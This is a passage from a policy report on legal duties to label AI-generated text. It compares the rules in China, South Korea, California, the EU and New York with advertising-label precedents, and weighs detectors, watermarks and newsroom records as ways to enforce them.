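None of this applies to text. If a newspaper used a large company's chatbot to produce an article and its illustration, the company would have to mark the illustration but not the article. The Act wouldn't require the newspaper to label either one, because it didn't make the system.

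The Act contains no explanation for the omission. One likely reason is that copied text loses its metadata. Another is that legislators were more worried about deepfakes. Neither is an argument against a visible label, which needs no hidden mark and would have been useful to CNET's readers.

### Gains and losses

| Part of the rule | China | South Korea | California (no duty for text) |
|---|---|---|---|
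| Trigger | AI generated the content | A company provides generative AI or a service that uses it | A large AI system created an image, video or audio |
| Wording | "AI" and "generated" or "synthesised", or a superscript "AI" | That generative AI produced the output | That the content is AI-generated, if the user wants a visible label |
| Placement | Start, middle or end of the text, or beside it; also in metadata | In the service; in the header or metadata of exported text | In the content, with a hidden mark |
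| Who must disclose | AI services, platforms and users who publish on them | AI companies, not their users | AI companies with over a million monthly users |
| Checking | Platforms, app stores and several authorities | The science ministry | State and local government lawyers |
| Penalty | Set by other laws | Up to 30 million won, suspended for at least a year | $5,000 per violation per day |

China's choice best serves readers who object to AI-generated text even when an editor has worked on it. The authorities also don't have to decide whether an editor's review was good enough, which is the hardest question under the EU's rules, and publishers can't avoid the label with a cursory review. But this gives publishers one less reason to review the text at all. A carefully checked article gets the same two-word label as an unread one, and the experiments on headlines suggest that readers will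 assume AI did everything in both cases. Metadata that lead back to an AI service can expose a mass producer of fake news, but they could also help the authorities identify an anonymous critic who used a chatbot to write a post.

South Korea regulates a fairly small number of companies that the ministry can find, and places no labelling duty on small newspapers. It also avoids disputes over how much AI use makes an article AI-generated, because the duty depends on what a company offers. However, the label is usually shown to someone who already knows that AI produced the text. This is especially bad for news, because readers are the only people in the chain who can't already know, and they may not see the label.

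California's law does not require labels on AI-generated text, where copying and pasting would remove them. Its duties fall on AI companies rather than newspapers, so it raises fewer of the First Amendment problems that threaten New York's bill. But it changes nothing for written news, where publishers still decide whether to tell readers about AI use.

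## What happened when advertising labels in the press became law?

Advertising is the closest precedent for making a press labelling habit a legal duty. Since 1912, American publishers that use the cheap postal rate for periodicals have had to mark paid articles "advertisement". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later acted against disguised advertisements in every medium. These rules have lasted, but in experiments most readers did not realise that a labelled article was an advertisement.

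### A condition of cheap postage

The 1912 rule was part of a law that funded the Post Office. If a publisher accepted money or any other benefit for printing "editorial or other reading matter", it had to mark the item plainly as an "advertisement". A publisher that left out the word could be fined $50 to $500. The same law required most publications to file and then print sworn statements twice a year naming their editors, owners and known creditors. The postal historian Richard Kielbowicz writes that people knew it as the Newspaper Publicity Law.

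One newspaper, preserved in Utah Digital Newspapers, dismissed the labelling rule as "bunk" and wrote that "no honest publication needed this law". That may well have been true, but Congress was worried about dishonest publications. A Senate committee reported a common belief that many periodicals were "secretly owned or controlled".

Two New York publishers sued, arguing that the law was meant "to regulate journalism" and that the Post Office had not asked for it and had even protested against it. The labelling rule did not mention the mail, and the government would enforce it through the criminal courts.

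In Lewis Publishing Co. v. Morgan (1913), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law as a condition of a subsidy. Newspapers travelled as second-class mail, on which the government lost about $70 million a year, while the rate for letters was 80 times higher. Congress could set conditions for this privilege if they were connected with its purpose. Publications designed mainly for advertising had not qualified for the cheap rate since 1879, so the government already had a reason to ask which parts of a newspaper were advertisements, and requiring publishers to mark them was a small further step.

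The decision was unanimous, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lewis Publishing Company v. Morgan*, but narrow. The Court stressed that it was not approving a general regulation of what newspapers publish. The decision therefore offers little support for New York's FAIR News Act, which gives publishers nothing in return for the label and would face the much stricter modern rules on compelled speech. A state could try attaching an AI label to a subsidy for local news, but a site with no staff and no named owner would be unlikely to apply.

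The rule is still in the U.S. Code, under *Editorials and Other Matter as "advertisements"*. Congress removed the $500 limit on the fine in 1994. The rule covers only publications entered as second-class mail, so it does not apply to news websites.

### The FTC's test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require labels without relying on a postal subsidy, because it enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. It first applied the ban to news-like advertisements in the press in 1967 and 1968. One was a newspaper column that looked like independent reviews of local restaurants, with details such as the chef's name and whether guests could dance. The FTC concluded that the column needed the word "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type close by. It also warned that an advertisement might imitate a news article so closely that the word would be "meaningless".

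Such advertisements are now known as native advertising or sponsored content. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) judges them by the overall impression they give. An advertisement is deceptive if it misleads reasonable people about its source in a way likely to affect what they do, even if its claims about the product are true. The FTC has applied this to websites that sold weight-loss pills through fake news reports with reporters' bylines. In one case it alleged deception even though some of the pages carried the word "Advertorial" in small print.

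A more detailed guide from the FTC's staff says that readers are likely to understand "Ad", "Advertisement" or "Sponsored Advertising Content". It says that "Promoted" is ambiguous, and that "Presented by" or "Sponsored by" may suggest that a company paid for an article without influencing it. The label should be immediately in front of or above the headline, both where readers first see the link and on the page it opens, because telling them only after they click is too late. The guide also advises against unfamiliar icons, which is a reason to prefer the versions of the EU's AI icon that include a word.

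Payment alone does not trigger the FTC's rule, which makes the rule less crude than the 1912 law but harder to apply. In one of the guide's examples, a shoe company pays a fitness magazine to publish "The 20 Most Beautiful Places to Vacation". The article needs no advertising label because it doesn't promote the company's shoes. Under the wording of the 1912 law, the same article in a magazine sent by mail would need a label because the magazine took money to print it.

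The two rules also bind different people. The 1912 law applies to editors and publishers. The FTC starts with the advertiser but has also acted against advertising agencies and others who helped create deceptive ads. Its policy covers only commercial speech, so it would not apply to an ordinary news article that a chatbot wrote.

Eight months after the guidance came out, about a third of native advertisements still did not comply with it, according to a study by the advertising technology company Polar that AList reported. That compliance rate is far better than the five AI disclosures in 100 that Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers. But the comparison makes advertising look better than it was, because paid articles with no sign of a sponsor are hard to find and count.

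### What readers made of "partner content"

The FTC's staff judge a label by whether readers recognise the advertisement as an advertisement. In most experiments, readers have not done so.

Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans ran two experiments for *Going Native* (2015). The first tested four labels, each in three positions, on a sponsored article. Of 242 participants, 17 (7 per cent) identified the article as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. Participants were seven times more likely to do so when the label used a word such as "advertising" or "sponsored" than when it read "brand voice" or "presented by".

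The second experiment tracked participants' eyes. Only 40 per cent looked at a label at the top of the page, compared with 90 per cent for one in the middle and 60 per cent for one at the bottom. People may skip the top because they expect a banner there. Even in this experiment only 17 per cent recognised the advertising, so many people must have looked at the label without realising that they were reading advertising.

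Many readers may miss a label at the start of an AI-generated text, where the EU requires it. Publishers could print the label twice, or put it between the headline and the first sentence, where it is harder to skip.

*Saving Media or Trading on Trust?* (Amazeen and Muddiman, 2017) repeated and extended this work. Readers again had trouble recognising native advertising, but those who were warned about the practice did better. This is encouraging for AI labels, since a campaign could explain them, though a warning given just before an experiment is much easier to remember than one from last year.

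Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018) report the most detailed test of label design in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition*. They recruited a representative sample of 800 American adults in early 2017. Most saw a 515-word article about online banking, sponsored by Bank of America, on a page from The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal or Vox. They varied the label's wording and prominence, and whether the bank's logo appeared with it.

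| Feature of the label | Version | Recognised the article as advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| | "Paid advertisement from" the bank | 12.0% |
| Prominence | Small, light grey text | 5.5% |
| | Large text on a red background | 11.0% |
| Sponsor's logo | Absent | 6.6% |
| | Present | 10.5% |

Wording had the largest effect on recognition. Replacing "partner content" with a plain statement more than tripled recognition, and making the label prominent doubled it. The logo's effect was only marginally significant. But even with the clearest wording, 88 per cent of participants failed to recognise the advertisement. The FTC's staff tell advertisers to improve a label if a "significant minority" of reasonable readers do not notice or understand it.

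The true rate of recognition may be somewhat higher. The researchers asked whether there was any advertising on the page and, if so, where. They acknowledge that some people may have understood the article's origin but taken "advertising" to mean banners.

Participants who recognised the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among those who didn't. The gap equals about nine points on a scale of 0 to 100, roughly double the usual penalty in the experiments on AI labels. However, the researchers could assign labels at random but couldn't control who recognised the advertisement. Those who did were younger and better educated on average, and they may have been more sceptical of publishers to begin with.

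If recognition does lower credibility, publishers benefit from labels that meet their obligations but that few people understand. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence from Mara Einstein's book *Black Ops Advertising* that publishers toned down their labels after advertisers complained that they were too recognisable. "Partner content" as a label for paid material, like CNET's "automation technology" as a label for AI, is accurate in a way, but readers have to know already what it means.

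### New York's label for AI performers

New York has since applied advertising law to AI. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires advertisements to disclose conspicuously any "synthetic performer", a digital figure made with generative AI or other software that looks like a human performer but not like any identifiable real one. The law took effect on 9 June 2026. According to Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), it was the first state law of its kind.

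The law firm Croke Fairchild points out that the duty to label depends on whether an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, not on whether it misleads anyone. That test is much simpler than the FTC's. It is also simpler than the FAIR News Act's "substantially composed" test, because an advertisement either contains a synthetic performer or doesn't. The law doesn't specify the label's wording or position. It exempts audio advertisements, the use of AI only to translate a human performer's words, and advertisements for films, games and similar works if the work itself uses the synthetic performer in the same way.

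The penalties are $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, the same as in the FAIR News Act. McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law does not expressly let private individuals sue, so enforcement would probably fall to the attorney general or another state agency.

The advertising law is fairer to the media than the FAIR News Act. It covers only businesses that produce or create an advertisement and have "actual knowledge" of the synthetic performer, and it exempts newspapers and broadcasters that merely carry the advertisement. The FAIR News Act has neither protection. Legislators could copy the knowledge requirement without weakening the label much, although some publishers might then avoid asking their suppliers whether they used AI.

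The law is a weak precedent for labelling text because it lets a business run an advertisement written entirely by a chatbot without disclosing the fact. It would also not normally apply to an invented reporter such as Drew Ortiz, because his portrait accompanied product reviews, not advertisements. Even if the reviews counted as advertisements, a still portrait might not count as a performance.

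### Payment is easier to define than AI use

A payment for an article involves two parties and usually leaves a contract, an invoice and a bank record, so an investigator who suspects an undisclosed payment knows which documents to ask for. A reporter can use a chatbot without involving anyone else and leave no record in the newsroom.

A labelling law based on payment can also apply to any amount, however small. The 1912 law has no minimum sum, so a publisher that takes $5 for an article has to label it. This works because the subjects of ordinary news articles do not pay for them. A threshold of zero for AI would require labels on articles whose reporters had used it only to transcribe an interview or check spelling. Any higher threshold brings back the problem of defining words such as "substantially".

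Payment can also be hard to classify. Nobody paid CNET to publish its explainer on compound interest, but the site made money from affiliate links. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as payment for publishing the article, but the affiliate contract would at least show how the site was paid.

The larger difference is that "advertisement" tells readers whose interests an article serves, while "AI-generated" reveals nothing about motive. Readers who see that an article is a bank's advertisement know to expect praise for the bank and silence about its rivals. But a newspaper can use a chatbot to report a council meeting fairly, and an AI label would not expose a human writer who was paid to distort it. Readers of the CNET explainers arguably had as much reason to care about the affiliate fees as about the AI.

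The FTC, however, takes consumers' preferences as given, without asking whether they are objectively justified. By that standard, an article's origin matters if readers would treat it differently once they knew that AI had written it, and the experiments on AI labels suggest that some would. The analogy with advertising is strongest for invented reporters, because a false biography misleads readers about the source of a text, just as a disguised advertisement does. It is weaker for an article published under a newspaper's own name, since the newspaper is the source and is responsible for it.

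### Labels that few people read

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2011) argue that mandatory disclosure fails almost everywhere, neither informing people nor improving their decisions, and that it often harms those it is meant to help. They blame the politics behind such laws, the incentives of those who have to disclose, and people's limited ability to use the information. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) adds that disclosure "cannot be fixed" but keeps growing more popular even though it fails.

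His main examples are fine print and long terms that people click through, which are very different from a two-word AI label. But the advertising experiments show that readers also miss or misunderstand very short labels. The point about popularity applies to AI labels too, since large majorities want them although nobody has shown that they help readers judge accuracy.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. It can work by changing what publishers do, even if few readers notice the label. To label paid articles correctly, somebody at the newspaper has to ask whether an article was paid for, and an editor can cite the law when an advertiser wants the label removed. Only a few outsiders then need to look closely, as when one marketer's tweet led to CNET's audit.

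How well a labelling law disciplines publishers depends on what they can do to avoid the label. A newspaper can lawfully avoid the word "advertisement" by refusing payment, which also removes the conflict of interest. The EU's exemption for checked text is similar, because checking should remove some of the errors. New York's exemption for rewritten text does not work this way.

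## Could anyone check whether a text was labelled correctly?

An investigator who suspects that a chatbot wrote an article can examine the text, look for a mark that the AI provider hid in it, or ask for the publisher's records. The text and the mark can help to show that AI produced the wording. That is not enough to establish a breach of EU law, because a publisher needs no label if somebody properly reviewed the article and takes responsibility for it. The investigator needs the records to find out about the review.

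### What detectors get right

A detector is software that estimates from the wording whether AI wrote a text. A false positive is human writing that it classifies as AI-generated, and a false negative is AI-generated writing that it misses. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured both errors in three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The Decoder reports that Pangram made almost no errors of either kind on medium and long passages, and that the other two kept false positives at or below 1 per cent on longer texts. All three were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, so a headline or a caption is probably too short to test.

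Three studies from 2026 cover a wider range of writing. The research group Epoch AI used 495 passages written before 2022 by 99 authors, along with passages by three leading AI models. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) used peer reviews of research papers, written in 2017 or earlier, and AI versions of those reviews. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of published papers that had been rewritten by AI.

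| Text | What the figure counts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages by human authors | Called AI | 0% | 0% |
| Human peer reviews | Called AI | 0% | 1% |
| AI passages from a short prompt | Missed | 0% | 1% |
| AI peer reviews | Missed | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| AI passages in a particular author's style | Missed | 10% | 11% |
| Human peer reviews polished by AI | Called AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Human abstracts rewritten by AI | Called AI | 64–80% | 38–49% |

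The detectors did very well when a text was entirely human or plainly AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) likewise found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI-generated texts. But a perfect score on a small sample doesn't prove that a detector is safe to use on thousands of articles. A detector that wrongly flags 1 human text in 100 still has a 13 per cent chance of flagging none of 200.

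Larger samples of old text are more informative, because anything from before ChatGPT is almost certainly human. Pangram flagged 5 (0.1 per cent) of 5,029 opinion articles that Russell and colleagues collected from before December 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran a newer commercial version on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two.

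The same team also used a free detector from Pangram's developer, which they had set to flag 1 per cent of human texts in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 per cent of those in English and 28.5 per cent of bilingual ones. A regulator therefore can't assume that an error rate from one collection of texts will hold for another. It would be sensible to run the detector first on a publisher's articles from before 2022, and to ignore its results for that publisher if it flags many of them.

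### Edited and mixed text

The results are much less reassuring for edited text, which newsrooms produce a lot of. In the last two rows of the table, a person supplied all the ideas and AI changed only the prose. The figures differ so widely partly because the researchers gave the AI different instructions and used different counting rules. Saha and colleagues told it to preserve the content and counted only a clear verdict of "AI". Karr and colleagues asked for a rewrite with at least some changes and counted any score of 0.5 or more.

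Whether these flags are errors depends on the law. China may require a label on an article that AI has polished, but New York's bill would almost certainly not. A detector can't determine whether a flag is an error, because it measures traces of AI in the wording, not how much of the reporting or thinking the journalist did.

Pangram and GPTZero can also return a verdict of "mixed". Treating it as evidence of AI use would catch more articles that combine human and AI writing, but would also produce more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positives rose about tenfold when the researchers both counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower-confidence ones.

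A newsroom could also evade detectors unintentionally. Business Insider's AI tool writes in the site's house style, and detectors missed about a tenth of the passages in which AI imitated an author. Nobody has tested whether they miss AI text written in a house style as often.

### Ten thousand articles

Suppose a regulator runs 10,000 articles through a detector, and 9 per cent of them are AI-generated, roughly the share in the American newspaper audit. Assume, for illustration, that the detector finds 90 per cent of these. It catches 810 of the 900 AI-generated articles and misses 90. The number of wrongful accusations depends on how often it flags the 9,100 human-written articles. A rate of 0.1 per cent matches Pangram's result on old opinion articles. A rate of 1 per cent is illustrative, but close to GPTZero's result on human peer reviews.

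| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated articles flagged | 810 | 810 |
| Human-written articles flagged | 91 | 9 |
| Share of accusations that are wrong | 10% | 1% |
| The same share if only 1.7% of articles are AI-generated | 39% | 6% |

The last row uses the share of articles that the audit flagged at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000. The detector is no worse there, but it has fewer AI-generated articles to find and more human-written ones to flag by mistake. A flag is therefore weakest as evidence against the newspapers that use AI least. At the higher error rate, 98 of the 251 flagged articles would be human-written.

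These figures cover only mistakes about who wrote the text. In the EU, a correct flag can still lead to a wrongful accusation, because the publisher may have reviewed the article. If editors had properly checked half of the 810 articles, another 405 accusations would be wrong. Better detectors would not reduce that number, which is more than four times the number of errors the detector itself would make at a rate of 1 per cent.

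Repeated flags are stronger evidence than a single one, but weaker than multiplying their error rates would suggest. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives cluster on particular websites, and Saha and colleagues warn that a writer's style could repeatedly cause the same error. The AI conference NeurIPS took some precautions when it rejected 178 position papers in 2026 for substantial AI use. According to Saha and colleagues, it considered how much of each paper Pangram had flagged, the authors' own declarations, and patterns in their submissions.

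Detectors are much safer for measuring AI use across many publishers, because researchers can correct a total for known error rates without accusing anyone. Visokay and colleagues did this for 5.1 million web pages and estimated that about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. A regulator could use the same method to check whether a labelling law was working. A flag on an individual text is a reason to question the publisher, but not to fine it.

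### How a watermark works in text

A watermark could give stronger evidence than a detector, because the AI provider puts it there on purpose. A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. In a common type of watermark, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the possible tokens in half, then makes the tokens in one half slightly more likely. The division changes at every step, so readers don't notice it. Anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count how many tokens come from the favoured halves.

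A human writer, who doesn't know the key, will choose favoured tokens about half the time. Suppose, for illustration, that the watermark raises that to 60 per cent.

| Length of text | Favoured tokens in the watermarked text | Chance that a human text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 200 tokens (about 150 words) | 120 | About 1 in 350 |
| 1,000 tokens | 600 | Less than 1 in a billion |

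A full-length article can thus provide very strong evidence, while a short item provides almost none. Editing also weakens the signal. If a reporter replaces half of a 200-token text with her own words, the expected count falls to 110, which about 1 in 11 human texts would reach. News is difficult even without editing, because a mayor's name, a date or a quotation can be written in few or no other ways, so these tokens carry hardly any signal.

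Images are easier to mark than text. A photograph has millions of pixels, and software can change many of them by amounts too small to see, but a 150-word news item has far less to change, and readers see every word. Unlike metadata, a text watermark is in the words themselves, so it survives copying and pasting if the copied passage is long enough. Extensive rewriting or translation can weaken it, even when nobody is trying to hide the text's origin.

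The watermark also fits the EU's labelling rule badly. A chatbot's draft may not need a label once someone has checked it, even though the watermark is still intact. If someone rewrites the draft without checking it, the watermark gets weaker but the text still needs a label. Watermarking would better match New York's exemption for rewritten text.

### What the EU's code concedes

Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge in the EU's Code of Practice that in most cases no single marking technique is effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems all at once. Providers who sign the code therefore normally have to combine metadata with a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The watermark is compulsory only above 200 tokens, and they note that it may be less reliable in shorter texts than in very long ones.

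Providers must offer a free tool for checking their marks. They may restrict the tool for text watermarks to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because it could give misleading results. An ordinary reader who doubts an article may therefore be unable to check it.

The code's drafters also considered detection without any mark, and judged it not "mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements. That seems too harsh for long, unedited AI text, given the 2026 results, but fair for edited text. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that no common benchmarks exist yet, so providers will at first test their marks by their own methods.

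Some of these gaps may narrow soon. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark checks work together, so that investigators don't have to try every provider's tool. But many AI-generated articles from before 2 December 2026, when the providers' transition period ended, will have no mark. A missing watermark proves very little, because the text may be human-written, too old, too short, too heavily edited or from a system that adds no mark.

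### Logs and sign-off notes

Mistakes in an article can hint at whether an editor checked it, which detectors and watermarks can't do. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and found invented or unsupported claims in 41, compared with 5 of 100 that it had classified as human-written. Outsiders can look for such errors without access to the newsroom, as Futurism did with CNET. But the presence or absence of errors doesn't prove whether an editor checked the article, because a careful editor can miss a mistake and an unchecked article can be accurate.

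Records can provide more evidence of how a text was written and checked. A chatbot's log shows what the reporter asked for and what the software wrote, and comparing that output with the published article shows how much of it people changed. The publishing system's version history can show who opened the draft and for how long. If an editor approved 1,000 words of AI text 20 seconds after first opening them, she can't have read them. A sign-off note that lists the documents she consulted and the people she called is better evidence of fact-checking than a name and a time, because an investigator can verify some of those details.

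Records also protect people from false accusations. Karr and colleagues want universities to consider drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation before punishing anyone whose work a detector flags. A reporter could defend herself in the same way. Russell and colleagues advise journalists to log their AI use as they write.

The publisher keeps the records, which is an obvious weakness. An editor can sign off with one click, and an editor under investigation could write a detailed note afterwards. Automatic timestamps are harder to fake, but they can't show what an editor was thinking about while a page was open. If a reporter used a chatbot on her own phone, the AI provider might be the only one with a copy of the text. But the EU's code makes it optional for providers to log that text, lets users control how long providers keep the logs, and creates no general duty to keep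 prompts.

Records that better prove how a text was written also reveal more about the reporting behind it. The objections to New York's subpoenas apply to chatbot logs too, since a reporter's prompts might include questions about the officials who want to see them. Even if no official ever asks for the records, reporters may write less down if they know the attorney general could obtain their notes.

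The simpler record in the first draft of the EU's code, with a date and a version, would reveal much less, but it would prove only that somebody approved the text. As a compromise, a judge or another independent person could see the fuller record and tell the authority only whether a real review took place. This would be slow and expensive, so it would suit a few serious cases but not thousands of missing labels.

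### Honest publishers pay

A legal duty to label AI-generated text removes the advantage of leaving it unlabelled only if publishers who break the law are likely to be caught. A small European website with an annual turnover of €200,000 could be fined at most €6,000. If its chance of being fined in a given year were 1 in 100, an illustrative figure, the expected cost of breaking the law would be at most €60, or 0.03 per cent of its turnover. Leaving text unlabelled would then be cheaper if labels drove away even a tiny share of the website's readers.

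The experiments on AI labels measured trust, not revenue, so nobody knows how many readers a label would drive away. But honest publishers bear whatever loss there is, and fear of scandal works best on established newspapers, which were already fairly likely to comply.

Detectors could make this worse. Karr and colleagues found that software designed to disguise AI text got more than 96 per cent of it past Pangram and GPTZero, while the detectors flagged many honestly edited abstracts. They conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. Saha and colleagues tested a different method of disguise, and both detectors still classified most of the disguised reviews as "AI" or "mixed". Whether disguised text is caught seems to depend on the method and the detector, but judging by both studies, an honest reporter who has AI polish her draft runs some risk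 of being flagged.

### Labelling everything

A publisher afraid of missing a label can put one on every article, but this can leave readers as poorly informed as having no labels at all. If 9 per cent of a newspaper's articles are AI-generated and all of them carry the label, a reader who sees it still knows only that the article has a 9 per cent chance of being AI-generated. Readers who want to avoid AI text would have to avoid the whole newspaper.

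Blanket labelling is tempting because the labelling laws mostly punish missing labels, not unnecessary ones. It also spares newspapers from deciding, article by article, whether AI wrote enough to require a label or an editor checked enough to qualify for an exemption. The loss of trust might discourage the first newspaper to try it. But if most of its competitors did the same, readers would probably stop noticing the labels, and the newspaper would lose almost no trust.

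The R Street Institute expects New York's bill to encourage blanket labelling, but the label's wording discourages it. A newspaper that printed the label on its reporters' own work would falsely declare that AI had substantially created the articles, and would in effect invite others to copy them. The EU's label doesn't have this implication about copyright, so a cautious European publisher has less reason to avoid blanket labelling. Its reporters might still object to an AI label on work they had done themselves.

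## Which parts of newsroom practice work without a newsroom?

Legislators can copy the practice of stating plainly, on the article itself, that AI wrote it, but they can't copy the promise that an editor has checked the text, because many of the people who must label their text have no editor. They also have to find substitutes for a newsroom's staff and reputation, and the ones they have tried so far are weak.

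### The six parts without an editor

**Placement** is the easiest of the six parts to copy. A line above the text needs no staff, and anyone can see whether it is there. But the label can be lost when the text is reused elsewhere. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT's answers drew on such sites, whose origin is unknown, before the November midterms. If an article on one of them had an AI label, people who read only the chatbot's answer might never see it. The European Commission suggests that deployers use contracts with their distributors to keep labels visible, but a website doesn't have a contract with every chatbot that draws on it.

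Only half of the wording in a newsroom's AI disclaimer works without a newsroom. "Generative AI was used to produce a draft" is equally informative on any site, provided it is true. "Reviewed, fact-checked and edited by our editorial staff" means nothing on a site run by one person with a chatbot, though that person can paste it in within seconds.

The test for when text needs a label has to change, because a blogger who is unsure whether her AI use was "significant" has no editor to ask. She needs a question she can answer alone, such as whether an AI tool wrote the first draft.

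**Who must disclose** also has to change outside a newsroom. In a newsroom, the publisher is the obvious choice. Elsewhere, the writer is most likely to know whether AI was used, but an authority can find a platform or a shop much more easily. China gives duties to both writers and platforms.

**Checking** does not work at all without a newsroom. AP had staff to check that its notes were accurate. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) describes one search-marketing professional who publishes thousands of articles a day. Nobody at that operation could check the labels, let alone the articles.

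The newsroom's informal penalty, a loss of trust, also fails, because a site that few readers remember has little trust to lose. The EU's maximum fine for a small company is 3 per cent of annual turnover, which is only about 11 days' revenue. Two operators of AI news sites, who according to Jordaan earned more than $2 million in three months from a single site, could probably afford such a fine.

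A state can also withhold a benefit. In July 2026 the French Sénat (2026) published a proposal to make official recognition as a press publication depend on not using generative AI disproportionately to produce articles. Recognition brings tax and postal advantages, so the proposal resembles the American postal law of 1912. Losing recognition would matter to a struggling magazine, but the proposal would matter much less to a site that is funded by advertising and has never applied for recognition.

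### Four texts under three rules

The table is based on the assumptions that AI wrote most of each text, that the publisher released it today for readers in all three places, and that New York's bill had become law. Where the answer is "probably" or "unclear", a court or an authority could easily decide the other way.

| Text | Label in the EU? | Label in New York? | Label in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
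| CNET's compound-interest explainer | Probably not | Probably not | Yes on a platform, probably on its own site |
| Unedited AI news site | Yes, for topics such as politics and health | Yes | Yes on a platform, probably on its own site |
| Listed company's sustainability report | Not if qualified staff checked it, otherwise yes | Probably not | Yes on a platform, unclear on its own site |
| Self-published book on health | Yes, unless somebody competent checked it | Probably not | Probably for an e-book, probably not in print |

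The unedited news site is the simplest case. The European Commission uses almost the same example, a website that posts AI-generated articles on EU policy without any deliberate review. New York would require the label because nobody has contributed enough writing to qualify for copyright.

New York's bill probably doesn't cover the report or the book, because neither is news, weather, traffic, sport or entertainment. A bill based on newsroom practice naturally covers news, but other kinds of text can do readers more harm. The Decoder's *Authors must disclose use of AI on Amazon Kindle* mentions AI-generated mushroom guides that confused edible and inedible species. The bill would probably let an author sell such a guide without a label.

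In the EU, a health book's author could avoid the label by having someone with relevant knowledge check the book. A nurse might be competent to review a book on dressing wounds but not one on chemotherapy. An author with no medical training who carefully reads her chatbot's output has probably not done enough. In the Commission's example of a climate book that needs a label, the platform hasn't reviewed the book either, which implies that an online bookshop could do the review, though few would want to pay for it.

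### Is compound interest a matter of public interest?

To avoid an EU label on its explainer, CNET could argue either that the article is not about a matter of public interest, or that its editors reviewed it properly and the company takes responsibility for it.

The first argument is quite good. The Commission's list includes any economic or financial "development" that people might debate, but compound interest is arithmetic, and nobody debates it. A regulator could reply that the list also includes consumer safety, though that more naturally means dangerous products. The regulator could also point out that the Commission treats investor information in company reports as a matter of public interest, but a listed company's results affect markets in a way that an explainer doesn't. An article about whether to cap credit card fees would clearly qualify, while "What Is Compound Interest?" probably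 wouldn't.

This result is unfortunate because the test depends on whether a topic merits debate or scrutiny, not on how much a mistake could harm the reader. Someone who plans her savings around a mistaken figure of $10,300 in annual interest is worse off than someone who misreads a town council's decision on parking.

CNET's second argument is weaker. Its process met the standard on paper, but an editor who examined the substance of the sentence about earning $10,300 should have questioned it. Three errors in one short explainer, and the corrections to CNET's other articles, would give an authority good reason to ask what the editors had actually done. CNET might have had trouble answering without detailed records.

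### The same label with the opposite meaning

CNET disclosed in a note that an AI engine had assisted with the article and that staff had checked it. Business Insider and Fortune also mention an editor when they disclose AI use, so regular readers of such notes might reasonably conclude that an AI label means "software drafted this and a person checked it".

EU law usually requires a label on AI-generated text only if nobody has checked it. In its full note, CNET said that editors had checked the article, so the note could hardly ever be both true and compulsory in the EU. It could be both in China, where checking doesn't remove the duty to label, and in New York, if the editors had checked the article without rewriting much of it.

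The two meanings can also get mixed up on the same news page. Suppose European publishers release 1,000 AI-generated articles on matters of public interest, and editors properly check 700 of them. If publishers label only the 300 they have to, every label marks an unchecked article. If they also label 200 of the checked articles to be open about using AI, only 300 of the 500 labelled articles (60 per cent) are unchecked. The extra labels help readers who object to any use of AI, but they make the label a less reliable warning for readers who worry about errors.

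Different wording would solve much of this. A checked article could be labelled "Drafted by AI, checked by [editor's name]", and an unchecked one "AI-generated, not checked". Publishers can already use the first label, but they have little reason to use the second, and EU law doesn't require it.

### Fifteen thousand news sites

Labels are most needed on sites that look like newspapers but have no newsroom. Two organisations keep public counts of these sites, but they define them differently.

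NewsGuard (2026), an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 "AI Content Farms" by March 2026 and reported that the number was growing by 300 to 500 a month. Jordaan reported 3,749 in July, an increase of fewer than 200 a month. Either growth has slowed or NewsGuard's analysts confirm sites more slowly than new ones appear. NewsGuard sells its list to advertisers, so it benefits if these sites alarm them.

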